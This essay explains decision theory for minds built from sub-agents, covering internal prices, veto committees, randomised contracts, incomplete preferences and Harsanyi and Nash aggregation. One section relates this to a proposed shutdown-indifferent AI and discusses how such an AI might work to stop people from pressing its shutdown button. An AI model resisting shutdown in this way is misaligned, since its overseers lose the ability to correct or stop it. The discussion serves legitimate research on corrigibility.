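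Weitzman uses ball bearings as an example of where setting quantities works well. If a factory runs short of them, the machines and materials needed later in production stand idle, whereas extra bearings sit in storage. He thought quantities would also work well for most other work that needs tight coordination. He also describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where nobody would want to set a price and hope that enough planes turned up.

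Prices do better when many independent producers can substitute for one another, because their errors partly cancel out and the cheapest producers make more of the output. Suppose several small workshops with unrelated cost errors share the bearing job, and their combined costs otherwise rise at the same rate as before. Even when each batch is worth 3 less than the last, the price does as well as the order with three workshops and better with four.

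A single mind would probably reserve some resources directly and set prices for others. A robot needs both hands at the same moment to lift a heavy pan, so it should reserve both. It could use a price to divide an afternoon among dozens of small chores, since little is lost if one chore gets ten minutes too many.

Tradable permits combine price and quantity controls, because the planner fixes the total and its parts trade shares of it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to such permits and finds that fixed shares can do better than tradable ones when the goods aren't perfect substitutes. For example, a permit to make noise at noon is a poor substitute for one to make noise at three in the morning, so a planner would have to be careful about letting its parts swap them.

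### When one mind needs a market

A planner might use prices to save calculation or to draw on knowledge it doesn't have. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, treats these as different problems. He argues that even a single mind with all the facts about a small economy would attach a number to each scarce resource and compare the numbers, rather than reconsider every connection between ends and means whenever something changed. These numbers are shadow prices, and a mind can use them without any buyers or sellers.

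Hayek thought that society's problem was harder because no single mind has all the facts. He wrote that to suppose one mind already knows everything relevant is "to assume the problem away". If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and people all over the world start to use less of it, most of them without learning what happened.

A planner made of many parts may fall somewhere between these cases. The part of the robot that works at the sink might detect that the tap is stiff today, and passing every such detail to the centre would take time. The more information the parts have that the centre lacks, the more Hayek's argument about society applies inside the mind. Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities also starts to matter then.

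The opposite question is why anyone gives orders if prices work so well. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker usually changes departments because a manager told him to, not because relative prices changed. He argued that using prices has its own costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. For long-term work, the buyer often can't yet describe what he will need, so it is cheaper to hire someone who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

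Managers can also choose how far to replace prices with direct instructions. In Coase's example, a department store can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it. Inside a mind with one goal, negotiating should take little effort because no sub-agent is trying to get a better deal for itself. Finding the prices still takes time and effort, which could easily outweigh the benefit for a small or urgent decision. As *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* observes, a company may hire its cleaning contractor on the open market, but the contractor doesn't auction tasks among its janitors.

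The evidence from real firms is thin and mixed. The reader who proposed the internal market claimed that firms rarely use internal prices but make much more money when they do. In their example, a couch that takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres would be charged 0.1% of the upkeep. Weitzman also thought that firms almost never used such prices, but he took this as evidence against them, because competition should have spread the practice if it worked so well. Ford and General Motors had run limited trials about a decade before he wrote, and both went back to more traditional planning. He admitted that this doesn't settle the matter, because firms may exist partly to deal with side effects and economies of scale that prices handle badly.

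Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an online reference article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, notes that the most efficient chess programs have not historically contained agents that bid against one another. This also counts against the idea that every efficient mind must contain a market, but counts less against Hayek's idea of a single mind that uses numerical values. A traditional chess program scores material, mobility and king safety on one scale, so it has exchange rates between them even though nothing inside it trades. Researchers have also built learning agents that act through an internal market, and *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) argues that such designs could help with several current problems in AI.

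### One goal or several

Prices can coordinate parts that serve one goal, but this doesn't show that parts with different goals will agree. The robot's sub-agents exchange hours at a common price because the planner has already decided how much clean floors and healthy plants each add to a well-kept house. The planner can also overrule a sub-agent that asks for too much, so the sub-agents are closely managed in the sense of *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, the February 2026 proposal. If the conditions for prices hold and the planner finds the right prices, the whole acts as a single expected utility maximiser, but only because the planner started with a single utility function.

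Suppose instead that the floor sub-agent and the plant sub-agent have separate terminal goals, and 20a − a² and 16b − b² are their own utility functions. The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so doubling the plant sub-agent's to 32b − 2b² doesn't change its preferences. But the doubling changes the split with the highest total from 7 and 5 hours to 6 hours each, and raises the shadow price from 6 to 8, so the two sub-agents' preferences don't determine which split is right.

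The welfare theorems don't determine the split either. Any split that gives the floors between 4 and 10 of the 12 hours is Pareto-optimal, because moving time would help one sub-agent only by hurting the other. A market could reach any of these splits if the sub-agents started with the right resources, so someone would first have to decide what each one starts with.

That decision can matter more than how much each part needs the time. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared selling a scarce good with rationing it. Prices were better at getting the good to those who needed it most when needs varied widely or incomes were fairly equal, and rationing was better when needs were similar or incomes very unequal. In a mind whose parts had their own goals and budgets, a rich part could buy most of the day for something it hardly cared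 about.

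## A committee choosing pizza: do bargaining sub-agents become one agent?

If the parts of a mind have separate terminal goals, no planner has decided how much one goal is worth relative to another. One simple arrangement is to give every part a veto. John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the restaurant kitchen comparison, argued in 2019 that a committee with vetoes describes many capable systems better than a single utility function does. In 2023 he argued almost the opposite, that the members of such a committee would make contracts with one another until the whole had a utility function. The dispute that followed is about whether a mind can take every sure gain without becoming a single utility maximiser.

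### Trading by unanimous consent

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with someone choosing a pizza. They prefer pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one alone. But if they already have one of the toppings, they won't swap it for the other.

A committee of two would choose the same way. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They change pizzas only if someone gains and nobody loses. They will move from cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but one of them will veto any swap between pepperoni and mushrooms.

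Nobody can use this committee as a money pump. Every trade it accepts raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so no series of trades can return it to where it started or leave it worse off.

Yet the committee's choices need not fit a utility function. Suppose the mushroom pizza came with a free drink that both members like. The committee would prefer this to the mushroom pizza alone, but the pepperoni lover would still refuse to give up pepperoni for it. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni would have the same utility as mushrooms with the drink and mushrooms without it, but those two can't be equal because the committee prefers mushrooms with the drink.

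Wentworth's general claim is that a committee like this can represent any consistent preferences, where "consistent" means that they contain no cycles. With a finite list of options, one can build the committee as follows:

1. Take a pair of options that the agent doesn't rank, such as pepperoni and mushrooms.
2. Write out a complete ranking of all the options that respects every preference the agent does have and puts pepperoni above mushrooms. Then write out another that puts mushrooms above pepperoni.
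3. Do the same for every other unranked pair, and give each ranking to one member.

All the members agree with the agent's actual preferences, and at least two disagree about each pair the agent doesn't rank, so the committee accepts exactly the trades the agent would.

This method usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is two for the pizza with two possible toppings. With three possible toppings, it would be three if the agent preferred one combination to another exactly when the first had all the toppings of the second plus at least one more. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

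Wentworth left gambles as an open problem, but statisticians had already studied a version of it. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of conditions for expected utility. The remaining conditions give a set of expected utility functions instead of just one. One could treat each function as a committee member with a veto.

These results are about describing choices, so they don't show that a mind really contains a committee. Wentworth separately expected that an AI able to work out a person's preferences from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one. One reader doubted that all of them would need to agree, since a majority might be enough to decide what gets a person's attention. Another replied that the parts strong enough to block a particular decision, considered on their own, look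 much like a committee that needs unanimous consent.

### A market with a hidden state

The committee also helps explain why some systems make different choices in what looks like the same situation. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are treated as different states.

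In a financial market, the hidden part of the state is who owns what. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders in a market for peppers and mushrooms. If a trader owns p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice wants to maximize p²m and Bob wants to maximize pm². When peppers and mushrooms trade one for one, Alice holds twice as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob holds twice as many mushrooms as peppers.

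An outsider then offers the market 200 peppers for 80 mushrooms, all or nothing. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 200 peppers and 100 mushrooms, the trade would lower her score from 4 million to 3.2 million, so the market refuses. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 100 peppers and 200 mushrooms, the outsider sees the same prices, but the trade would raise Bob's score from 4 million to 4.32 million, so the market accepts.

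Economists say that a market like this has no *representative agent*, meaning no single imagined agent whose choices match those of the whole market. Wentworth concluded that a market can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit.

### Two offers that the market should not refuse

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, accepted that a market with vetoes is hard to exploit but thought it would pass up sure gains. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second.

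If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers, and Bob would have ended up where he started. Alice could then have given Bob one of the two, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Soares thought capable traders would find a way to do this, because they want the peppers.

Wentworth pointed out that this requires a side payment outside the market's ordinary prices. Soares replied that the traders would try hard to find a way to make side payments, and that they could sometimes gain without them. Suppose an outsider will toss a coin and then offer Alice and Bob a deal. On heads, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and on tails their outcomes are reversed. If they agree before the toss to accept either deal, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

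Soares also thought Wentworth was asking the wrong question about the market's preferences. Alice gaining 25,000 peppers is a different outcome from Bob gaining them, so a market may reasonably treat the two differently. It has hidden preferences only if one considers just the total number of peppers.

Deciding how Alice and Bob should divide the gain is harder. Their utility functions have no common unit, so the functions alone can't determine the split. Soares accepted this and said the traders would also need some shared idea of what is fair.

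By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mostly about which systems to study. Wentworth noted that the pancreas and the brain's thalamus won't start making side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. He was concerned with systems clever enough to notice the gains, which would include a mind made of capable sub-agents.

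### Exchanging vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) turns Soares's objection into a more general argument. John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one. John therefore vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

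John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would give up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David would give up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The exchange might be unfair to David, though. If people offered pepperoni much more often than anchovy, he would often lose anchovy and rarely gain it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. When John and David sign, they draw random numbers that decide whether each of them loses his veto. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before.

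Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. To keep the frequency of anchovy unchanged, John must give up his veto with probability 1 and David must give up his with probability 7/9. The table shows the probability, in 125ths, that they end up with each pizza.

| Final pizza | No contract | Both give up vetoes for certain | Randomised contract |
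|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 |

The randomised contract shifts a probability of 6/125 from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. This raises each man's average utility from 3.024 to 3.072. In this example the simpler contract also helps them both, but John gets most of the benefit, with his average rising to 3.104 and David's to 3.056.

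Both men gain on average, but either can still be unlucky. John might have a mushroom pizza, see it replaced by anchovy, and never be offered pepperoni.

### From one contract to one utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if, as here, the agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. They claim that a randomised contract can then always move some probability from a worse option to a better one.

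If the pattern never occurs, the preferences fit a utility function. Options that the agent doesn't rank against each other can go into a group, and the groups form a single ranking from worst to best. For example, when David keeps his veto with probability 2/9, the pair will never swap anchovy or pepperoni for the other. But they now rank both above mushroom and below sausage, so both can have the same utility.

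A committee with strongly incomplete preferences therefore always has a reason to sign another contract, and the process can stop only once the committee has a utility function. If several contracts would help, the members have to bargain over which one to sign. Wentworth and Lorell don't specify the result and assume only that the bargaining doesn't break down.

The members end up with a utility function that ranks pizzas. To act as one expected utility maximiser, the committee must also apply a consistent exchange rate to gambles. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this.

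### What the contract takes for granted

The contract has to be enforceable. If John and David have an anchovy pizza and someone offers them pepperoni, David would rather use his old veto, and nothing in the example physically stops him. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the parties can make any contract and will keep it. For a mind made of sub-agents, that leaves enforcement unexplained, which is one of the main problems a theory of internal bargaining has to solve.

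The timing of the contract matters too. If the pair already had an anchovy pizza before they discussed a contract, they would never end up with mushroom, so John's veto would be worth nothing to David, who would have no reason to sign. A co-author acknowledged in a comment on the post that the argument doesn't cover cases where one of the trades has zero probability.

The members are also oddly short-sighted. They plan ahead when they sign the contract, but then judge each offer only by whether they like the new pizza better. Someone who planned ahead while trading might accept a mushroom pizza they disliked so they could swap it with one of the many vegetarians offering sausage. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two solutions. The members could judge each pizza by what they expect it to lead to. Its value would then change as time ran out or as they learned more, so the contract would need to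 be a flexible policy. Alternatively, evolution or a designer could have done the planning and produced members that don't plan.

Finally, John and David need to agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell hope that bets or insurance between the two could replace the missing deal. Private information can also prevent a deal, especially when the parts of a mind can misreport what they want.

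### Keeping the gaps and taking the gains

This dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building an AI that has no preference between being shut down sooner and later, even when one comes with a slightly better result. Such an AI would have no reason to spend resources getting people to press the shutdown button or stopping them. The proposal fails if capable agents with incomplete preferences always end up completing them.

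Thornley replied that the pizza committee passes up gains only because its decision rule is bad. He first suggested that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This is the rule that would stop someone from taking back their apple minus a cent, and Gustafsson's argument for expected utility excludes it. Thornley defends the rule by arguing that it never makes anyone choose something they like less, because it only decides between options they don't rank.

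He also proposed a broader rule, under which an agent should look ahead and reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. If they refuse both offers, they keep the mushroom, but if they accept both, they get pepperoni, which they both prefer. The rule therefore forbids them to keep the mushroom. They may still end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, so they get the benefit of the contract without ranking those two.

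If they don't know that pepperoni is coming, they may keep the mushroom pizza and miss out. But Thornley thought this gives them no reason to change their preferences, any more than failing to buy a winning lottery ticket does.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades will come. When someone offers anchovy, John and David can only guess whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley answered by treating anchovy as a gamble that might later turn into pepperoni. If the committee can't rank that gamble against mushroom, it does nothing wrong by keeping the mushroom.

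Another reader thought that it does do something wrong. Accepting anchovy, and then pepperoni if it comes, never leads to a result that the committee ranks below mushroom, and sometimes leads to one that it ranks above. Surely it should prefer that plan. Thornley showed that this principle produces a cycle. Suppose someone can't rank apples against oranges, even when one of them comes with an extra cent or costs a cent. By the reader's principle:

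- They should prefer an orange to a coin toss between an orange minus a cent and an apple plus a cent.
- They should prefer that coin toss to an apple.
- They should prefer an apple to a coin toss between an apple minus a cent and an orange plus a cent.
- They should prefer that coin toss to an orange.

The reader later withdrew the objection in that form. On a related question, Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a principle that compares gambles by how likely they are to produce good outcomes.

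Thornley also argued that completing one's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose someone must choose an apple or an orange now. There is a 50% chance that they can later swap an orange for a better apple, and otherwise they can later swap an apple for a better orange. They will miss an improvement half the time whether they always pick apples, always pick oranges or pick at random. Wentworth answered that such examples only make the agent indifferent to completing its preferences, and that they depend on there being very few possible trades. He expected completing them to be better in a world with more possible trades.

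### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the case for Thornley's side. An agent that follows Petersen's rule looks at the plans still open to it and removes any that it likes less than another, or that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. It can then pick any plan that remains.

Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it follows this rule. One version of the proof covers an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Another version covers an agent that reasons backwards from the end, and doesn't need that condition. The proofs apply to decision problems of any finite size, so they answer Wentworth's worry about small examples, at least for an agent that knows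 what might happen and how probable it is.

This seems to refute the claim that only a utility maximiser can take every sure gain. It leaves open whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this gradual change *trammelling*.

Petersen argues that it won't happen if the agent has considered all the possibilities in advance. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

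Some trammelling can occur when unexpected options appear, but Petersen proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the best option in each class always remains open. For instance, an agent that ranks apples by size and oranges by size, but can't rank any apple against any orange, can always choose either the largest apple or the largest orange.

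The pizza committee doesn't meet this condition. It ranks sausage above both mushroom and anchovy but can't rank those two against each other, so its options don't fall into separate classes. The theorem that protects the gaps may therefore have little bearing on committees whose members agree on the best option but disagree about everything in between.

Wentworth objected that the agent does all its trammelling at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. An AI that picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then work to prevent anyone from pressing it, even though it could have picked another plan.

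Petersen replied that a complete ranking would make the wrong predictions about the agent's other choices. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses a good apple over an orange and sometimes the reverse. Treating it as indifferent would wrongly predict that it would always choose the orange if an extra cent came with it. Petersen also explained that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to stop the AI from interfering with the button. The two agreed that the important question is whether such an agent would refuse to give anything up to influence the button, but Petersen had not yet proved that it would.

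Thornley was still developing the proposal in September 2025. Some critics have also changed their arguments. One granted that an agent can follow Petersen's rule, but thought that an equally powerful agent with complete preferences would often be simpler and just as easy to build. A writer on the other side argued in May 2026 that the theorems distract from more practical questions, such as which agents are easier to train and which ones people will want to use. The two largely agree that a capable mind could keep gaps in its preferences, but disagree about whether ordinary training would produce such a mind.

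### Representative agents and the cost of a deal

*Why Not Subagents?* ends with a challenge to economists: "why aren't you rich yet?" The paper's reasoning is that if a market has no representative agent, the market's members could all gain from a suitable contract, and anyone who arranged it could take a share.

Economists have good reasons to doubt that ordinary markets have representative agents. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 how demanding the condition is. For total demand to be the same however wealth is divided, each person's demand for a good must have the form

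xᵢ = αᵢ(p) + β(p)wᵢ

where p stands for the prices and wᵢ for that person's wealth. The first term can differ from person to person, but β must be the same for everybody. In other words, people may have different tastes, but they all have to spend an extra dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob fail this test, because Alice would spend two-thirds of an extra dollar on peppers and Bob would spend one-third.

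In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that when the condition fails, the rationality of individual traders guarantees very little about the behaviour of the market as a whole. Even if every trader maximises a utility function, the market's total demand minus its total supply has to meet only a few weak requirements. It must change smoothly enough with prices and depend only on relative prices, and the value of what traders want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell. Almost any pattern of demand that meets these requirements could come from a market of perfectly rational traders.

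These results support Wentworth's 2019 description but don't contradict his 2023 argument. They concern whether the total demand of people who buy and sell at given prices looks like one person's demand, whereas John and David rewrite the rules under which they will trade. A reader who searched the economics literature reported finding no general proof that a market can't have a utility function in Wentworth and Lorell's broader sense.

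The closest economic idea to their argument is the *Coase theorem*, which comes from Ronald Coase's 1960 work. If the parties' rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at first.

Suppose one part of a mind wants to play music, which is worth 10 to it in some internal currency, and another wants quiet for reading, which is worth 15. If the reading part has the right to decide, the music stays off. If the music part has that right, the reading part can pay it 12 to turn the music off. The room is quiet either way, as long as the payment doesn't change how much each part values music or quiet.

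Now suppose that reaching an agreement uses up 6 units of value. The two parts would gain only 5 from a deal, so they won't make one, and whichever part started with the right gets its way. If that was the music part, the music stays on. In the same way, John and David keep whichever of mushroom or anchovy they already have. Losses from bargaining can therefore leave a mind with the path-dependent choices that Wentworth described in 2019, even if all its parts are clever enough to see what they are missing.

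One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* imagined applying the contract to San Francisco Bay Area residents who keep vetoing one another's building projects. An entrepreneur could work out a probability with which each resident would give up each veto, so that everyone expected to gain. Few people have become rich this way, probably because it is hard to explain those probabilities to a whole neighbourhood and hold everyone to them.

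The parts of a mind might bargain more easily than neighbours, since they share a body and can exchange information quickly. But a pizza committee lacks the internal currency that made the deal over music easy. John and David have no money to offer each other, so they trade in probabilities instead. Even if bargaining took no time or effort, Coase's theorem would not determine how the parts divide the gains. In the music deal, the reading part could have paid anything between 10 and 15 for quiet.

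## Two goals and one cake: merging into a single utility function

Two parts of a mind that can gain by cooperating still have to decide how to divide the gain. They could settle this for every future choice at once by merging into a single agent. Suppose the parts know each other's utility functions, so neither can lie about what it wants. What would the merged agent want?

### Harsanyi's theorem

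Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the standard answer. He was writing about societies, but his theorem applies equally well to two sub-agents, Alice and Bob. It needs three conditions:

- Alice and Bob each meet the four conditions for expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), and they agree about probabilities.
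- The merged agent meets the same four conditions.
- If one option is at least as good as another for both Alice and Bob, the merged agent finds it at least as good too. If it is also better for one of them, the merged agent prefers it. This is the *Pareto condition*.

Apart from an added constant, the merged agent's utility must then be a weighted sum

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are Alice's and Bob's utilities and both weights are positive.

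It may seem surprising that these conditions force the merged agent to add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Alice's utility for an apple is 0.6, meaning that she would just as soon have a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the merged agent's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. The value of an apple for Alice and a strawberry for Bob follows in four steps:

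1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Alice has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which toss they get, so the merged agent can't care either.
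2. The merged agent values a toss at the average of its two results. Since two coconuts are worth 0, the apple and strawberry together must be worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.
3. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the merged agent must rank Alice's fruit as she does. Suppose it gives a value of 0.7 to a banana for Alice and a coconut for Bob. Her apple alone is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
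4. Two bananas are worth 1, so a banana for Bob alone must be worth 0.3, and his strawberry alone is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The apple and strawberry together are worth 0.57.

The weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The argument depends mostly on its first step, which a critic could dispute. An agent that disliked inequality would prefer the toss in which Alice and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, but the Pareto condition rules out this preference.

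According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply several other proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a merged agent that only slightly violates the Pareto condition still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They also depend on the units, since doubling all of Bob's utilities would halve his weight. Harsanyi's original condition, that the merged agent is indifferent whenever both parts are, allows a negative weight, so an agent that wanted Alice to get coconuts could satisfy it. Harsanyi suggested the stronger Pareto condition in a footnote.

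### Weights and slices

Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake, and Alice gets a share x. If each values cake linearly, so that half a cake is worth half as much as a whole one, the merged agent maximises w₁x + w₂(1 − x). With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving Alice everything scores 0.51 and an even split scores 0.50, so Bob gets nothing.

The result is less extreme if the first few bites matter most. With square-root utilities, the merged agent maximises w₁√x + w₂√(1 − x), and the best split satisfies

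x / (1 − x) = (w₁ / w₂)²

| Alice's weight to Bob's | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Any split | 50% to 50% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 100% to 0% | 55% to 45% |
| 2 to 1 | 100% to 0% | 80% to 20% |

Richard Ngo, who proposed coalitional agency, used the linear case in March 2025 to argue that merging this way is too inflexible. Neither Alice nor Bob would agree to join an agent that gave the other the whole cake. An agent that weighted them equally would be indifferent to how the cake was divided, so anyone could get it to move the whole cake from one of them to the other by offering an extra crumb. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities has no term for fairness.

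Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had not really imagined what linear utility is like. Someone with linear utility doesn't mind risk, so Alice would happily accept slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none otherwise. Greenblatt suggested an agent that weights each person's utility equally and gives all the cake to whoever is easier to serve.

For example, suppose Alice eats only chocolate cake and Bob only lemon, and they have one hour a day for baking. An hour makes 10 slices of whichever flavour has cheaper ingredients that day, or 8 slices of the other. Each flavour is cheaper half the time. If they split every hour equally, each averages 4.5 slices a day. If they bake only the cheaper flavour each day, each averages 5.

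Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers but thought it would fail with slightly less ideal ones. Each side would have a reason to misreport its costs, and to leave once it realised it would get no more cake. An outsider could also exploit the arrangement. If a friend of Alice's sold pies cheaply on condition that Alice ate them, the merged agent would start spending Bob's resources on feeding Alice.

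### The loser of the coin toss

Another commenter argued that Alice and Bob can hardly avoid a weighted sum if they want an efficient merger. They should keep looking for a better merger until no Pareto improvement in their expected utilities is left. If they can also choose between mergers at random, every Pareto-efficient merger maximises some weighted sum. With square-root utilities, each division of the cake corresponds to its own pair of weights, so bargaining over cake amounts to bargaining over weights. With linear utilities, they may need to toss a coin to decide which of them the new agent will serve.

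*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds that the parties must all use the same weights, at least when the effects of their decisions add together. Suppose Alice can take 2 slices for herself or give Bob 3, and Bob can take 2 for himself or give Alice 3. If each counts their own slices double, Alice compares 4 with 3 and takes the 2, and Bob does the same. If they use equal weights, each gives the other 3, so both end up with 3 slices instead of 2. Parts of a mind that control different decisions would therefore need to agree on weights even if they never fully merged.

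A coin toss can also help when utilities aren't linear. A commenter in a related discussion imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. An even split would be worthless to both. An agent that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 51% and 49%. The AI with the worse chance would refuse to merge on those terms, but both might accept a coin toss to choose the goal.

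Ngo had two objections to the coin toss. First, an expected utility maximiser values a toss at the average of its results, so it can never prefer the toss to both results. A pair that prefers to toss a coin is not acting as a utility maximiser, even if it becomes one after the toss. Second, the loser gets nothing from keeping the deal and will want to break it.

The second objection is more serious if the loser still exists and can break the deal. One commenter described a procedure that avoids this, in which two AIs jointly supervise the construction of a replacement, hand over their resources and shut down. Ngo thought this would work only if their programs contained explicit utility functions to merge. There is no obvious way to take a weighted sum of two neural networks that nobody can interpret. It is even harder to imagine the parts of a human mind shutting themselves down, since hunger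 that loses a coin toss at noon will return by evening.

Ngo compared the problem to a marriage. Spouses who make decisions separately will sometimes undermine each other's efforts. One spouse could prevent this by making every decision and weighing the other's wishes fairly, but the other couldn't ensure that this fair treatment continued. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept some waste. This is a good objection to merging parts that continue to exist after the merger, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum would be the wrong goal for an agent whose parts could trust it.

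### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash had proposed a fairer way to divide the cake in 1950. His rule is a *bargaining solution*, which selects one agreement from all those the parties could reach. It starts from the utilities d₁ and d₂ that they would get without a deal, and selects the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

If Alice and Bob value cake linearly and get none without a deal, the product is x(1 − x), where x is Alice's share. An even split scores 0.25, an 80–20 split scores 0.16, and giving everything to one side scores 0, so the rule selects the even split. If Alice could keep 40% of the cake without a deal while the rest spoiled, the rule would give her 70% and Bob 30%, because each would then gain 30% of the cake by agreeing.

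This avoids having to compare units. If Bob's utilities double, so does every product, and the same agreement still has the largest one. Nash proved that maximizing the product is the only rule that is unaffected by such rescaling, is Pareto-optimal, treats parties in identical positions alike, and gives the same answer when some rejected options disappear.

Alice and Bob could apply the rule once, when they choose how to merge, and then hand over to an agent with fixed weights. They could also build an agent that maximises the product of their expected utilities in every choice. The second agent would be fairer, but it would not be an expected utility maximiser, because it would prefer a coin toss for the whole cake to either result of the toss. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, while the product is 0 if either of them is certain to get the whole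 cake.

This violates independence, since mixing the same third lottery into two options changes how the agent ranks them. The agent is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob. If each option is mixed with a 50% chance of giving the cake to Bob, the first becomes a coin toss between Alice and Bob, while the second still gives it to Bob for certain. The agent should still be indifferent, but it prefers the coin toss.

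### Should a fair agent give up independence?

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, thinks that the condition should go. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would suit him very well, and they will certainly go if he gets it. The following utilities, chosen for illustration, fit the story:

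| Utility for | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If California were not a possibility, the product rule would choose Boston, which scores 4 to Atlanta's 3. When California is possible, falling back on Boston gives Alice 2 and Bob 5.2, for a score of 10.4, while falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 5, for a score of 11, so the rule chooses Atlanta. Bob already does so well if the California offer comes, which is likely, that Alice should get her way if it doesn't. A weighted sum could never switch like this, because the two plans differ only in where the couple live if the offer doesn't come.

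*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay by a critic of the condition, gives the standard argument for it, which is that people can exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback and pay a cent to change it to Atlanta. If the offer doesn't come and they now consider only the cities still open to them, they prefer Boston and pay another cent to change back. They have then spent two cents to return to their original plan. If the offer does come, they have wasted one cent.

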